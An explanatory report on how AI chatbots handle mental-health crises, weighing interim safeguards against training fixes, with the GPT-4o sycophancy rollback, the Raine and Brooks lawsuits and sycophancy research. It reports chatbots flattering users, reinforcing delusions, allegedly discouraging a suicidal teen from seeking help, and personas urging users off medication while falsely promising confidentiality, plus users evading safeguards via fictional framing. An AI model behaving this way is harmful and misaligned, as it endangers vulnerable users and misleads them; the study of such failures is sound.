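# Short-term safeguards and long-term training fixes for AI chatbots already in wide use: how the trade-off is argued

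## How chatbots came to handle high-stakes conversations, and what went wrong

AI chatbots are programs that reply to messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022. It drew about 71% of internet traffic to generative AI around the end of 2025, according to PolitiFact. The same program that drafts an email or explains a chemistry problem will also reply at any hour to someone who is lonely, suicidal, living with an abuser or losing touch with reality. A conversation is high-stakes when a bad reply could contribute to serious harm. Chatbots have sometimes handled such conversations badly, partly because of how companies train them.

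People who agree on this still disagree about the remedy. Some want interim safeguards, which limit the harm from a model already in use without changing the training that causes its bad replies. One example is a filter that detects signs of suicide risk and shows a helpline number. Others want the effort to go into training fixes, which are changes to the data, the reward or the training method meant to remove the model's tendency to give bad replies. Many want both and disagree about how to divide the effort.

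Users turned ChatGPT into something close to a counselor, though OpenAI did not build it as one. PolitiFact cites an April 2025 analysis in Harvard Business Review that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common reason for using generative AI. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, researchers at the nonprofit institute Data & Society, describe people who turn to chatbots during anxiety spikes and late-night loneliness because the programs are inexpensive, always available and rarely judgmental. The products were also becoming friendlier. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, audited 59 language models released since 2018 and found that expressions of intimacy toward users rose quickly in mid-2024, about when OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o and competitors released theirs. In a report quoted by PolitiFact,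 OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need other people less.

### From training text to a reply on the screen

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous body of text and has a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, repeatedly predict the next word. After each guess, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the correct word would have received a higher probability. The result is a language model that can continue almost any text in a matching style. The procedure doesn't favor kind continuations over cruel ones. The training text includes despairing forum threads and conspiracy theories, so the model tends to continue a despairing opening with more despair. Developers can filter the text beforehand, but a model trained on no despairing text would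 probably be worse at recognizing despair.

Post-training then teaches the model to behave as an assistant. It often starts with human-written example answers for the model to imitate, usually followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The standard reward model gives each reply a score *r* and is fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

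Much of the trouble can start with this score, which reflects what raters liked. People tend to like agreement, and if raters even slightly favor replies that take the user's side, training can amplify that preference into sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Raters also judge replies immediately, without seeing how the user is doing weeks later, so a reply that feels warm but leaves someone worse off can still earn a high score.

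Developers can also use post-training to teach a model to respond better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a method that starts with detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, to recognizing sensitive conversations and telling wanted replies from unwanted ones. Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors write ideal answers and rate the model's answers, and the company post-trains the model on that basis.

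Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, but the company can quickly rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions may tell the model to mention a helpline when someone talks about suicide. They may also make matters worse by asking it to be a chatty companion that keeps the conversation going. The model generates each reply from all the text it has been given, including its own earlier replies and, in some products, details saved from previous chats. If those earlier replies went along with a user's despair or grand theory, they become part of the text the model continues. This makes it harder to keep long chats safe, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in them.

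Classifiers run alongside the chatbot. They are separate models that label messages, for example as showing suicide risk, and usually attach a probability to the label. A classifier only labels messages, so someone has to decide at what score the system reacts and what it does then: show a crisis referral (a reply or notice that points the user to a helpline, emergency service or professional), refuse the request, end the chat, alert a human reviewer, or do nothing. A router, which is software that decides which model answers a message, can use the same kind of signal. OpenAI uses one to move sensitive conversations that began with other models to models it considers safer. If the detection misses the signs, the conversation stays with the original model.

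The outermost layer consists of product features. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions and widened access to crisis hotlines. Since September 2025 it has offered parental controls, which include safety notifications to a teenager's parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who could name a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. These alerts bring in another person but don't change the chatbot's reply, and a bad reply may already have caused harm by the time that person is notified.

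### The number of people involved

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the share of its users who show signs of serious distress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that it had more than 800 million weekly users, and PolitiFact multiplied the shares by that figure to estimate the number of people affected. By February 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. The last column below applies the October shares to the February figure, on the untested assumption that the shares have not changed.

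| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week at 800 million users | People a week at 900 million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

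These are OpenAI's own estimates, and outsiders cannot check them without its data. The company warned that they may change significantly as its methods improve. One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would overstate the total.

Rare events are also hard to count. A detector's recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are true cases. OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those false alarms alone would produce a reading of 0.1%, two thirds of the published figure for suicidal planning or intent. Missed cases would make the reading too low, and OpenAI gave no margin of error. Even if the published figure were ten times too high,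 the true number would still be 120,000 people a week.

The table shows how many people were in distress, and distress was common long before chatbots. It doesn't show how many of these people received a bad reply or how many were harmed by one. Public evidence of what a bad reply can look like comes mostly from individual cases.

### Adam Raine and Allan Brooks

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. The lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues set out the parents' allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), and no court had tested them when the complaint was filed.

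The parents allege that over a few months ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to being his closest confidant. When he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT responded as if this were a common source of comfort. Later, they allege, it gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it out of sight. By March 2025, according to the complaint, he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service.

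Some of these allegations concern training. The Raines call GPT-4o sycophantic by design and quote OpenAI's concession that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." Others concern what happened after training. By the family's count, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It assigned a probability above 50% to 181 of them and above 90% to 23. The parents allege that no flag ever ended a conversation, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books. The system gave a score of zero to a photograph their son uploaded in his last hours, even though it bore directly on his plan.

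If those counts are right, the classifier failed on the final image but had worked often enough before it that even a system set to react only to scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to act. On this account, no one had decided what a high score should trigger.

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy that was "not caused by ChatGPT," Claims Journal (2025) reported. The company said the teenager had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that had recurred for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using the product for suicide or self-harm. According to Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, OpenAI also claimed that he got around the safety measures by telling the chatbot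 he was building a character for a story. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. Edelson called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot in the way it was programmed to act.

The two sides disagree about what caused the death, and a court will have to address that. Their descriptions of the chats conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. A chatbot can give out a helpline number and also make things worse, even in the same message, and the Raines themselves allege that some of the replies about methods included crisis resources. The more than 100 referrals are therefore very weak evidence of the quality of the other replies.

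For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks was certain he had discovered a new branch of mathematics, after long exchanges with a chatbot that kept reinforcing the belief. His case involved no death and, according to public accounts, no talk of suicide. Singh and Garofalo, who retell the story from The New York Times, blame a simulated intimacy convincing enough to weaken his grip on reality. They also argue that a system tuned for engagement gives the least reward to the reply that would dispel the belief.

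His experience exposes a gap that the Raine case does not, because a suicide-risk classifier would find nothing to flag in a man's excitement about mathematics. Any single reply calling his idea promising could pass as ordinary encouragement, but the damage builds up over hundreds of them. To interrupt it, the model would have needed to disagree with him, or another part of the system would have needed to review the whole conversation and detect a delusion.

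### The lawsuits that followed

In 2024, before the Raine suit, a parent sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The company denied the allegations. In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI. Four of those cases concern suicides and three concern delusions that ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. Orlins lists Brooks among the plaintiffs. By late February 2026 a California court had coordinated some of the cases into a single proceeding. Florida sued OpenAI in June.

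*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints, filed on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include failing to discourage suicide and encouraging paranoia and delusions, and they also object to sycophantic models and guardrails that users can easily get around. Of the five private suits, three concern the user's own mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed those three with other firms, alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that he then died by suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, the plaintiffs in the other two suits, allege that months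 of conversation brought on psychosis, from which they are recovering. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, December 1, 2026) reported 33 coordinated suits.

The lawsuits are poor evidence of how often chatbots do harm. The people who sue are not a representative sample of users, and the coordinated claims center on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they are also weak evidence about later models. The lawsuits do show that plaintiffs and state officials are no longer waiting for researchers to agree on the cause. OpenAI says it is still changing how it trains its models and still working out how to test them in long conversations about mental health. Meanwhile, more than a million people a week may be bringing thoughts of suicide to the current version. The question is what developers owe current users while researchers study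 the causes in training.

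## What separates an interim safeguard from a training fix

Interim safeguards and training fixes can be told apart by where they act, whether they remove a cause of the bad replies or only block their effect, and whether the company would have reason to withdraw them once the cause was gone. These criteria work better than the common labels "short-term" and "long-term", because OpenAI once replaced a faulty model in about a day, while a helpline notice can stay in a product for as long as the product exists.

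A measure can act in the model's weights, in its instructions, around the model (as classifiers and routers do) or in the product (as break reminders do). Engineers can usually say at once where a measure acts, because they know what they changed. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work similarly, into pretraining, post-training, tests before release and monitoring afterward. But knowing where a measure acts isn't enough to tell whether the problem will come back.

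The question about causes is harder because a harmful exchange has a chain of them. Users reward flattering replies, training turns that preference into a tendency to flatter, the model flatters someone who is losing touch with reality, and the person acts on it. Here "cause" means whatever in the data, the reward or the training method gives the model the tendency. One way to check whether a measure addresses the cause is to imagine the company training its next model the same way. If the tendency would return, the measure only blocked the effect.

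If training had stopped a model from giving the bad reply, some measures would serve little purpose and could be withdrawn, while others would still be worth keeping.

A training fix changes how a chatbot is trained in order to remove an unwanted tendency. An interim safeguard doesn't change the training and is no longer needed once a training fix works. Some measures fit neither description.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

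On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review published on May 2, traced the change to training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores replies on several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and gives each signal a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

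A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the replies are unchanged and neither signal is faulty.

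Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company had no release test that tracked sycophancy. It launched the model because of the good results, and later called that the wrong decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds that users in the trial were also more likely to come back daily. It gives the same cause as OpenAI but states it more firmly, saying that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI wrote only of an "early assessment" in which several changes may have played a part.

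The company responded in several steps.

| Date | Step | Where it acted | Effect on the cause in training | Kind of measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 27, late at night | OpenAI rewrote the system prompt | Instructions | None | Interim safeguard |
| April 28, over about 24 hours | It put the previous version of GPT-4o back | Weights, by swapping one set for another | Undid one training run but left the recipe unchanged | Interim safeguard |
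| By May 2 | It reviewed its reward signals | Knowledge of the recipe | Identified a likely cause | Groundwork for a training fix |
| Announced May 2 | It promised sycophancy tests that could block a launch | The decision to release | None, though a failed test can force retraining | Permanent check |
| August 7 | It released GPT-5, which it had trained with a penalty for sycophancy | Weights, through the reward | Changed the reward | Training fix |

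Changing a system prompt can soften a tendency that the prompt didn't create, which makes it easy to mistake the old prompt for the cause. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared leaked copies of the old and new instructions. The old prompt told the model to "match the user’s vibe," and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old wording for the behavior. Willison reports that the company later confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. It is less clear how temporary the workaround was. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the new model, that it had also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service. It added that system prompts are easy to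 modify but affect replies less than changes in post-training do.

The rollback is the step most open to argument. It changed the model weights in use and removed the product of the faulty training run, so someone could fairly call it a fix for that fault. But OpenAI trained nothing new. If it had built the next update with the same training signals, weighted the same way, the flattery would probably have returned. The version restored to hundreds of millions of people had also been criticized by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes a post in which he called "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the late-March version that OpenAI put back. That version had gains in math, science and coding that the company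 didn't want to lose. OpenAI publicly described its behavior as more balanced, which may have been true by comparison with the update it replaced.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, listed both kinds of remedy as a single plan to refine "core training techniques and system prompts." The new prompt reached users in three days, while the training fix took more than three months. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and if the grader in the tests resembled the one that supplied the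 reward, some of the gain may reflect the model learning to satisfy that grader.

### What counts as the cause

In its review, OpenAI blamed a reward signal for one bad update. Whether training on people's preferences causes sycophancy in general is disputed, and the answer determines which changes to training would remove a cause.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three models, using the weights their developers had published after each stage of training. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and whether it gave flattering or evasive advice about personal dilemmas. After the stage in which a model imitates example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy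 as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports the more usual view. It analyzes what happens when the reward stays fixed and training pushes harder toward high scores. It proves that sycophancy rises when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies the model would have given before this training. Say 30 of 100 possible replies are sycophantic. Training toward high scores will make sycophancy more common if 12 of the 20 highest-scoring replies are sycophantic, but less common if only 3 are.

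The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A tendency must exist before it can be amplified, and Yang and colleagues found plenty of it early in training. Their models are also a limited guide to ChatGPT. They have only 3 to 8 billion weights, their preference training learned from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, and their developers had no thumbs-up data comparable to ChatGPT's. Even in these models, the early stage doesn't explain everything. In one of them, the opinion score rose by nearly 14 points after training on example answers, and most of that rise came after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

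Most plausibly, the thumbs signal caused the April surge on top of an existing tendency toward sycophancy, which would also explain why the restored version was sycophantic. Removing the signal would then end the surge but leave the older tendency in place. Yang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between removing sycophancy from a finished model and preventing it from the start, and they recommend changes to the data from pretraining onward. A training fix is therefore defined by its aim, since a company can sincerely try to remove the cause and be wrong about what the cause is.

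### Cases that strain the definitions

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon move some conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, when the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before replying. The router is an interim safeguard because it changes no weights, so the original model keeps all its faults. But it works only because another model has already had a training fix, and it applies that fix only to the conversations that the system flags.

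OpenAI's routing safeguard is a rare case of one that a company removed after retraining. On October 5, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, to handle distress better. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes the company's claim that Instant now did as well as the reasoning model on conversations involving distress. OpenAI therefore began routing these conversations to Instant when users had picked the automatic setting or another model without extended reasoning. On December 11, it ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. Storyboard18 reported that month that the routing safeguard was no longer in place, and that OpenAI considered the newer GPT-5.2 Instant good enough for these conversations.

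If OpenAI was right about Instant, it withdrew the safeguard because the reason for it had gone, as the definition requires. But it had other reasons to stop switching. Users had complained about it, and Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives a financial motive. A company can say a safeguard is no longer needed when it is really withdrawing it to save money. To tell the difference, outsiders would need test results for the default model from before the withdrawal, preferably from someone other than the company.

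A developer might collect several hundred replies that encouraged users to hide their distress from their families, write a better answer for each, and train the model on the pairs. This changes both the data and the weights, so it looks like a training fix. The model may learn that people in distress need others around them, or it may learn only to avoid certain phrases when a family comes up, in which case the training works much like a filter built into the weights. The developer can find out by testing situations the list leaves out, such as a user who hides despair from a roommate or one who mentions it only after 200 messages about something else. If the model improves there too, the training has changed the underlying tendency. Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to call the retraining an attempted training fix.

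Researchers can make a language model's replies less sycophantic by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. They first run the model on pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and average the difference between the resulting activations. This gives a direction, *v*, that tracks sycophancy. During a conversation, they can then replace each activation *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. Yang and colleagues found such directions in all three of their models.

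Steering works inside the model but changes neither its weights nor its instructions, so it does not fit any of the usual locations for a measure. A developer could even store the same constant shift as an extra set of weights and get the same replies. Classified by location, steering would then count as a change in the weights instead of a safeguard, even though users would notice no difference. It is more consistent to classify a measure by whether it removes the cause of the problem. Steering is an interim safeguard in either form, because training the next model the same way would bring the tendency back, and the developer would have to find the direction and subtract it again.

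**Notes carried from one conversation to the next.** In May 2026 OpenAI combined retraining with notes from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. A question that looks harmless on its own may look different next to what the same person wrote last week. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. It also trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up over a conversation and to use the notes with care.

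The package is easier to classify in parts. Teaching the model to recognize growing danger is a training fix. The notes supply facts about conversations the model can't access, which training can't provide. They would remain useful with an excellent model, so they aren't interim, although they operate outside the model, as the router does.

The safety notifications in ChatGPT's parental controls rely on automated detection and trained reviewers. When these find possible signs of serious self-harm, a parent may receive a message with only the information needed to protect the teenager. These alerts would still be useful even if every chatbot reply were good, because the danger often comes from the teenager's life, and a parent can sit with the child, call a doctor or make the home safer. They are therefore a permanent protection. They also serve partly as an interim safeguard, because today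 they may also bring in a parent after the chatbot has answered badly, and better training would remove that reason for them.

This matters for the argument over how to divide effort between safeguards and training. Good training may eventually make a router unnecessary, but it will not make parental alerts unnecessary. People who defend alerts by pointing to the faults of current models are relying on a reason that will no longer apply once those faults are fixed, when a more durable reason is available.

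### The older dispute over near-term and long-term risks

The distinction between short-term safeguards and long-term training fixes is easy to confuse with a debate among AI researchers about near-term and long-term AI, which began well before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists," who want to focus on AI that exists or soon will, and "futurists," who want to focus on far more advanced AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of near-term concerns, and AI with broad superhuman capabilities as a long-term one. They thought it was a mistake to treat the two as disconnected.

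The dispute over chatbots is about how to respond to a danger that both sides take seriously, whereas the dispute over near-term and long-term AI risks is about which dangers deserve attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate matters of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its impacts lie, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. Two engineers who both worry about a suicidal teenager using ChatGPT this week agree on all four, because they have in mind the same system, date, evidence and harm, but one may still want a better classifier and the other a better reward signal.

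The disputes are connected. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that research directions and policies chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and a person who mainly fears future systems might favor training fixes in the hope that the methods will carry over to those systems. Someone who cares only about today's users also has enough reason to favor training fixes, because a suicide-risk classifier would have missed Allan Brooks's case.

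For the same reason, proposals to reconcile the older camps don't apply well to the chatbot debate. *Bridging the gap* suggests that those camps borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from law, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. In the chatbot debate, people already share the main reason for acting, that bad replies can hurt people in crisis, but they disagree about the policy.

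## The case for putting safeguards on deployed systems first

The argument for adding safeguards before anyone has repaired the training has four premises:

1. Chatbots already in use are harming people now.
2. No adequate training fix will arrive soon.
3. At least one safeguard that companies could add today would prevent more harm than it causes.
4. Adding it would not delay the training fix so long that the gain is lost.

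If all four are true, a company that waits for the fix allows harm it could have prevented. Timing matters as much as the harm itself. If the fix were due next week, a safeguard would have little time to do good. If adding the safeguard delayed the fix by a year, it could do more harm than good even if it worked as intended.

People who call for safeguards rarely set out the whole argument. They stress the harm and the urgency, but most don't mention delay. Several also want better training.

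### Who is asking for what

The American Medical Association (AMA) appealed to Congress for chatbot safeguards in the spring of 2026, as Bossetta reported in *AMA Says Congress Must Act To Ensure Safety Of AI Chatbots* (2026). In letters to the leaders of three congressional caucuses, it warned that "immediate attention is required," according to TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots*. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, asks Congress for six measures in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*. Chatbots should say clearly that they are machines and never pose as clinicians. They should not diagnose or treat anyone unless the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed them as medical devices. They should recognize signs of a crisis and refer the person to a hotline or human care. Minors should get stricter standards and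 no advertising, health conversations should have strong privacy protection, and developers should keep monitoring their products and report serious incidents.

Crisis referrals fit the argument best of the measures on this list, because they could immediately limit the harm from a badly trained model. Privacy rules and incident reports are permanent protections that are worth having no matter how soon a training fix arrives.

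Clinicians who work on suicide prevention ask for more detailed changes to how chatbots handle conversations. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Allen Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now. Whiteside wants chatbots blocked from giving any reply that encourages self-harm, romanticizes suicide or gives information about methods. The chatbot should first work out whether the person plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and direct them more firmly toward other people as their distress rises. In an acute crisis, it would offer to connect the person to 988, the American crisis line, and keep suggesting ways to lower the stress during the call. She also wants chatbot companies to help pay for the crisis services that would receive these users. Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University,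 doubts that OpenAI will act without pressure, because a safer product would be less engaging and less profitable.

People share scripts online that tell a chatbot to act as a therapist and never refer them to a professional. Whiteside proposes that the chatbot decline the role, repeat that it is a machine and help the person think of someone to talk to.

Consumer groups concentrate on the companies' legal duties. For *No license required*, a report from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. The tester played an adult who was unhappy with an antidepressant. The characters at first discouraged stopping the medication abruptly, but two eventually supported coming off it under the chatbot's supervision and supplied a personal plan. One of the two urged the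 user to follow the plan over the doctor's advice. All five claimed that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data. The tests show that a warning given early in a chat may not last, but five conversations are too few to show how common these behaviors are.

The two groups want regulators to enforce existing consumer law, and legislators to make chatbot companies liable for harm, as makers of other products are. They also want mandatory safety testing, published results and a ban on general-purpose chatbots that falsely claim a license or promise privacy. Testing before release would do little for people already using an untested model, but enforcing Character.AI's existing rules against characters that give medical advice could help them sooner.

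In an Undark article, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of Data & Society ask for changes that a company could make on its own. They say that when a user shows signs of self-harm, growing despair or psychosis, the chatbot should tone down its replies, stop echoing delusions and direct the person to human support. The company should record the risk it detected, what it tried and where that failed, for independent reviewers to check. They also want some rules adopted immediately, including bans on chatbots claiming to be physically present, proposing to meet in person or flirting with minors.

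Ziv Ben-Zion, who studies trauma and the brain at the University of Haifa, calls for regulation in Calcalist's *No one knows what’s going on between me and my ChatGPT*. He says a chatbot should stop as soon as someone talks about suicide and refer them to a professional. It should also stop when a user begins to treat it as a substitute for a romantic relationship. He thinks chatbots could be very valuable if a person supervised them behind the scenes. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* describes other researchers' proposal for a "Good Samaritan AI," an independent program that would watch for dangerous patterns in a conversation, warn the user and point to support. Its proponents also want enforceable standards and age verification.

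Ben-Zion and Whiteside both want a referral, but Ben-Zion would then end the conversation, while Whiteside would continue it until a human has taken over. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, give a reason to prefer Whiteside's approach. They warn that an abrupt refusal can add to the distress of someone who came for support. Calls to "add safeguards now" therefore cover measures that could affect the same person quite differently.

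### How much delay a safeguard is worth

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers, not measurements, shows how the four premises depend on one another. Let *h* be the weekly harm from bad replies without a safeguard, *e* the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, and *c* the new harm the safeguard adds each week. Let *T* be the number of weeks until a training fix ends the harm, and *d* the number of weeks the safeguard delays that fix.

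Without the safeguard, the total harm before the fix is *hT*. With it, the weekly harm falls to (1 − *e*)*h* + *c*, but lasts for *T* + *d* weeks. The safeguard is better if

((1 − *e*)*h* + *c*)(*T* + *d*) < *hT*

Suppose a fix is 26 weeks away, and adding a safeguard would delay it by *d* weeks and cause new harm equal to 5% of the original weekly harm. If the safeguard prevents half the original harm, 55% remains each week. The safeguard then reduces total harm as long as 0.55 × (26 + *d*) is less than 26, which allows a delay of about 21 weeks. If it prevents only a tenth of the harm, 95% remains, and the delay can be no longer than about 1.4 weeks.

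The same calculation works for any date. The longest delay worth accepting is *T* × *n*/(1 − *n*), where *n* is the net share of harm prevented, *e* − *c*/*h*. In the table, *c* is always 0.05*h*.

| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Longest acceptable delay, fix due in 8 weeks | Fix due in 26 weeks | Fix due in 104 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.5 weeks | 21 weeks | 85 weeks |
| 0.25 | 2 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 26 weeks |
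| 0.1 | 0.4 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 5.5 weeks |

The delay to training work that a safeguard can justify grows faster than the amount of harm it prevents. A safeguard that prevents five times as much harm as another justifies a delay more than 15 times as long. Weak safeguards are worth adding only if they take almost nothing away from the work on training, while a strong one can justify a long interruption. If a safeguard causes as much harm as it prevents, the company shouldn't add it even if doing so causes no delay.

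The calculation measures every harm in the same unit, but *h* includes deaths and psychotic episodes, while *c* might consist mostly of people who feel dismissed when a chatbot recites a helpline number. There is no agreed way to weigh these harms against each other. Someone who gives a death enormous weight will accept almost any number of irritated users to prevent one, but should also count the possibility that a badly timed refusal contributes to a death.

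It also assumes the fix ends the harm completely. If the fix removes only 70% of the harm, and the company withdraws the safeguard when the fix arrives, then delaying the fix does less harm. The safeguard that prevents half the harm would then justify a delay of about 47 weeks instead of 21. An imperfect fix therefore strengthens the case for safeguards, and gives the company a reason to keep the safeguard afterward.

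A safeguard can reduce total harm and still change who is harmed. Suppose bad replies harm 100 people a week, and a stronger safeguard cuts that to 55 but delays the training fix from week 26 to week 36. By the time the fix arrives, 1,980 people have been harmed instead of 2,600. But 550 of them are harmed during the extra ten weeks, when an on-time fix would have protected everyone. The safeguard itself harms 180 people, some of whom the original chatbot might have treated well. A company could reasonably accept that trade to spare 620 people overall, but it would be choosing whom to protect.

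### Are chatbots harming people now?

Heavy use of chatbots is much easier to establish than harm. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Clarke's *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice* describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners, in which 76% said that AI was hurting their clients' wellbeing. That deserves some attention, but therapists mostly meet people who are already struggling, and they compete with chatbots for clients.

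Skeptics object that nobody has shown how much of the suffering the chatbots caused. OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case, and causation is hard to establish in other cases too. People often turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed and can't afford or find a therapist, so distress and chatbot use would go together even if the chatbot had no effect. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes how little clinicians, policymakers and the public know, and largely blames the companies' secrecy. Even critics of the companies are unsure. In Frances's *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (2025), the software engineer Justin Angel lists whether sycophancy-induced psychosis is real among the questions that still need research.

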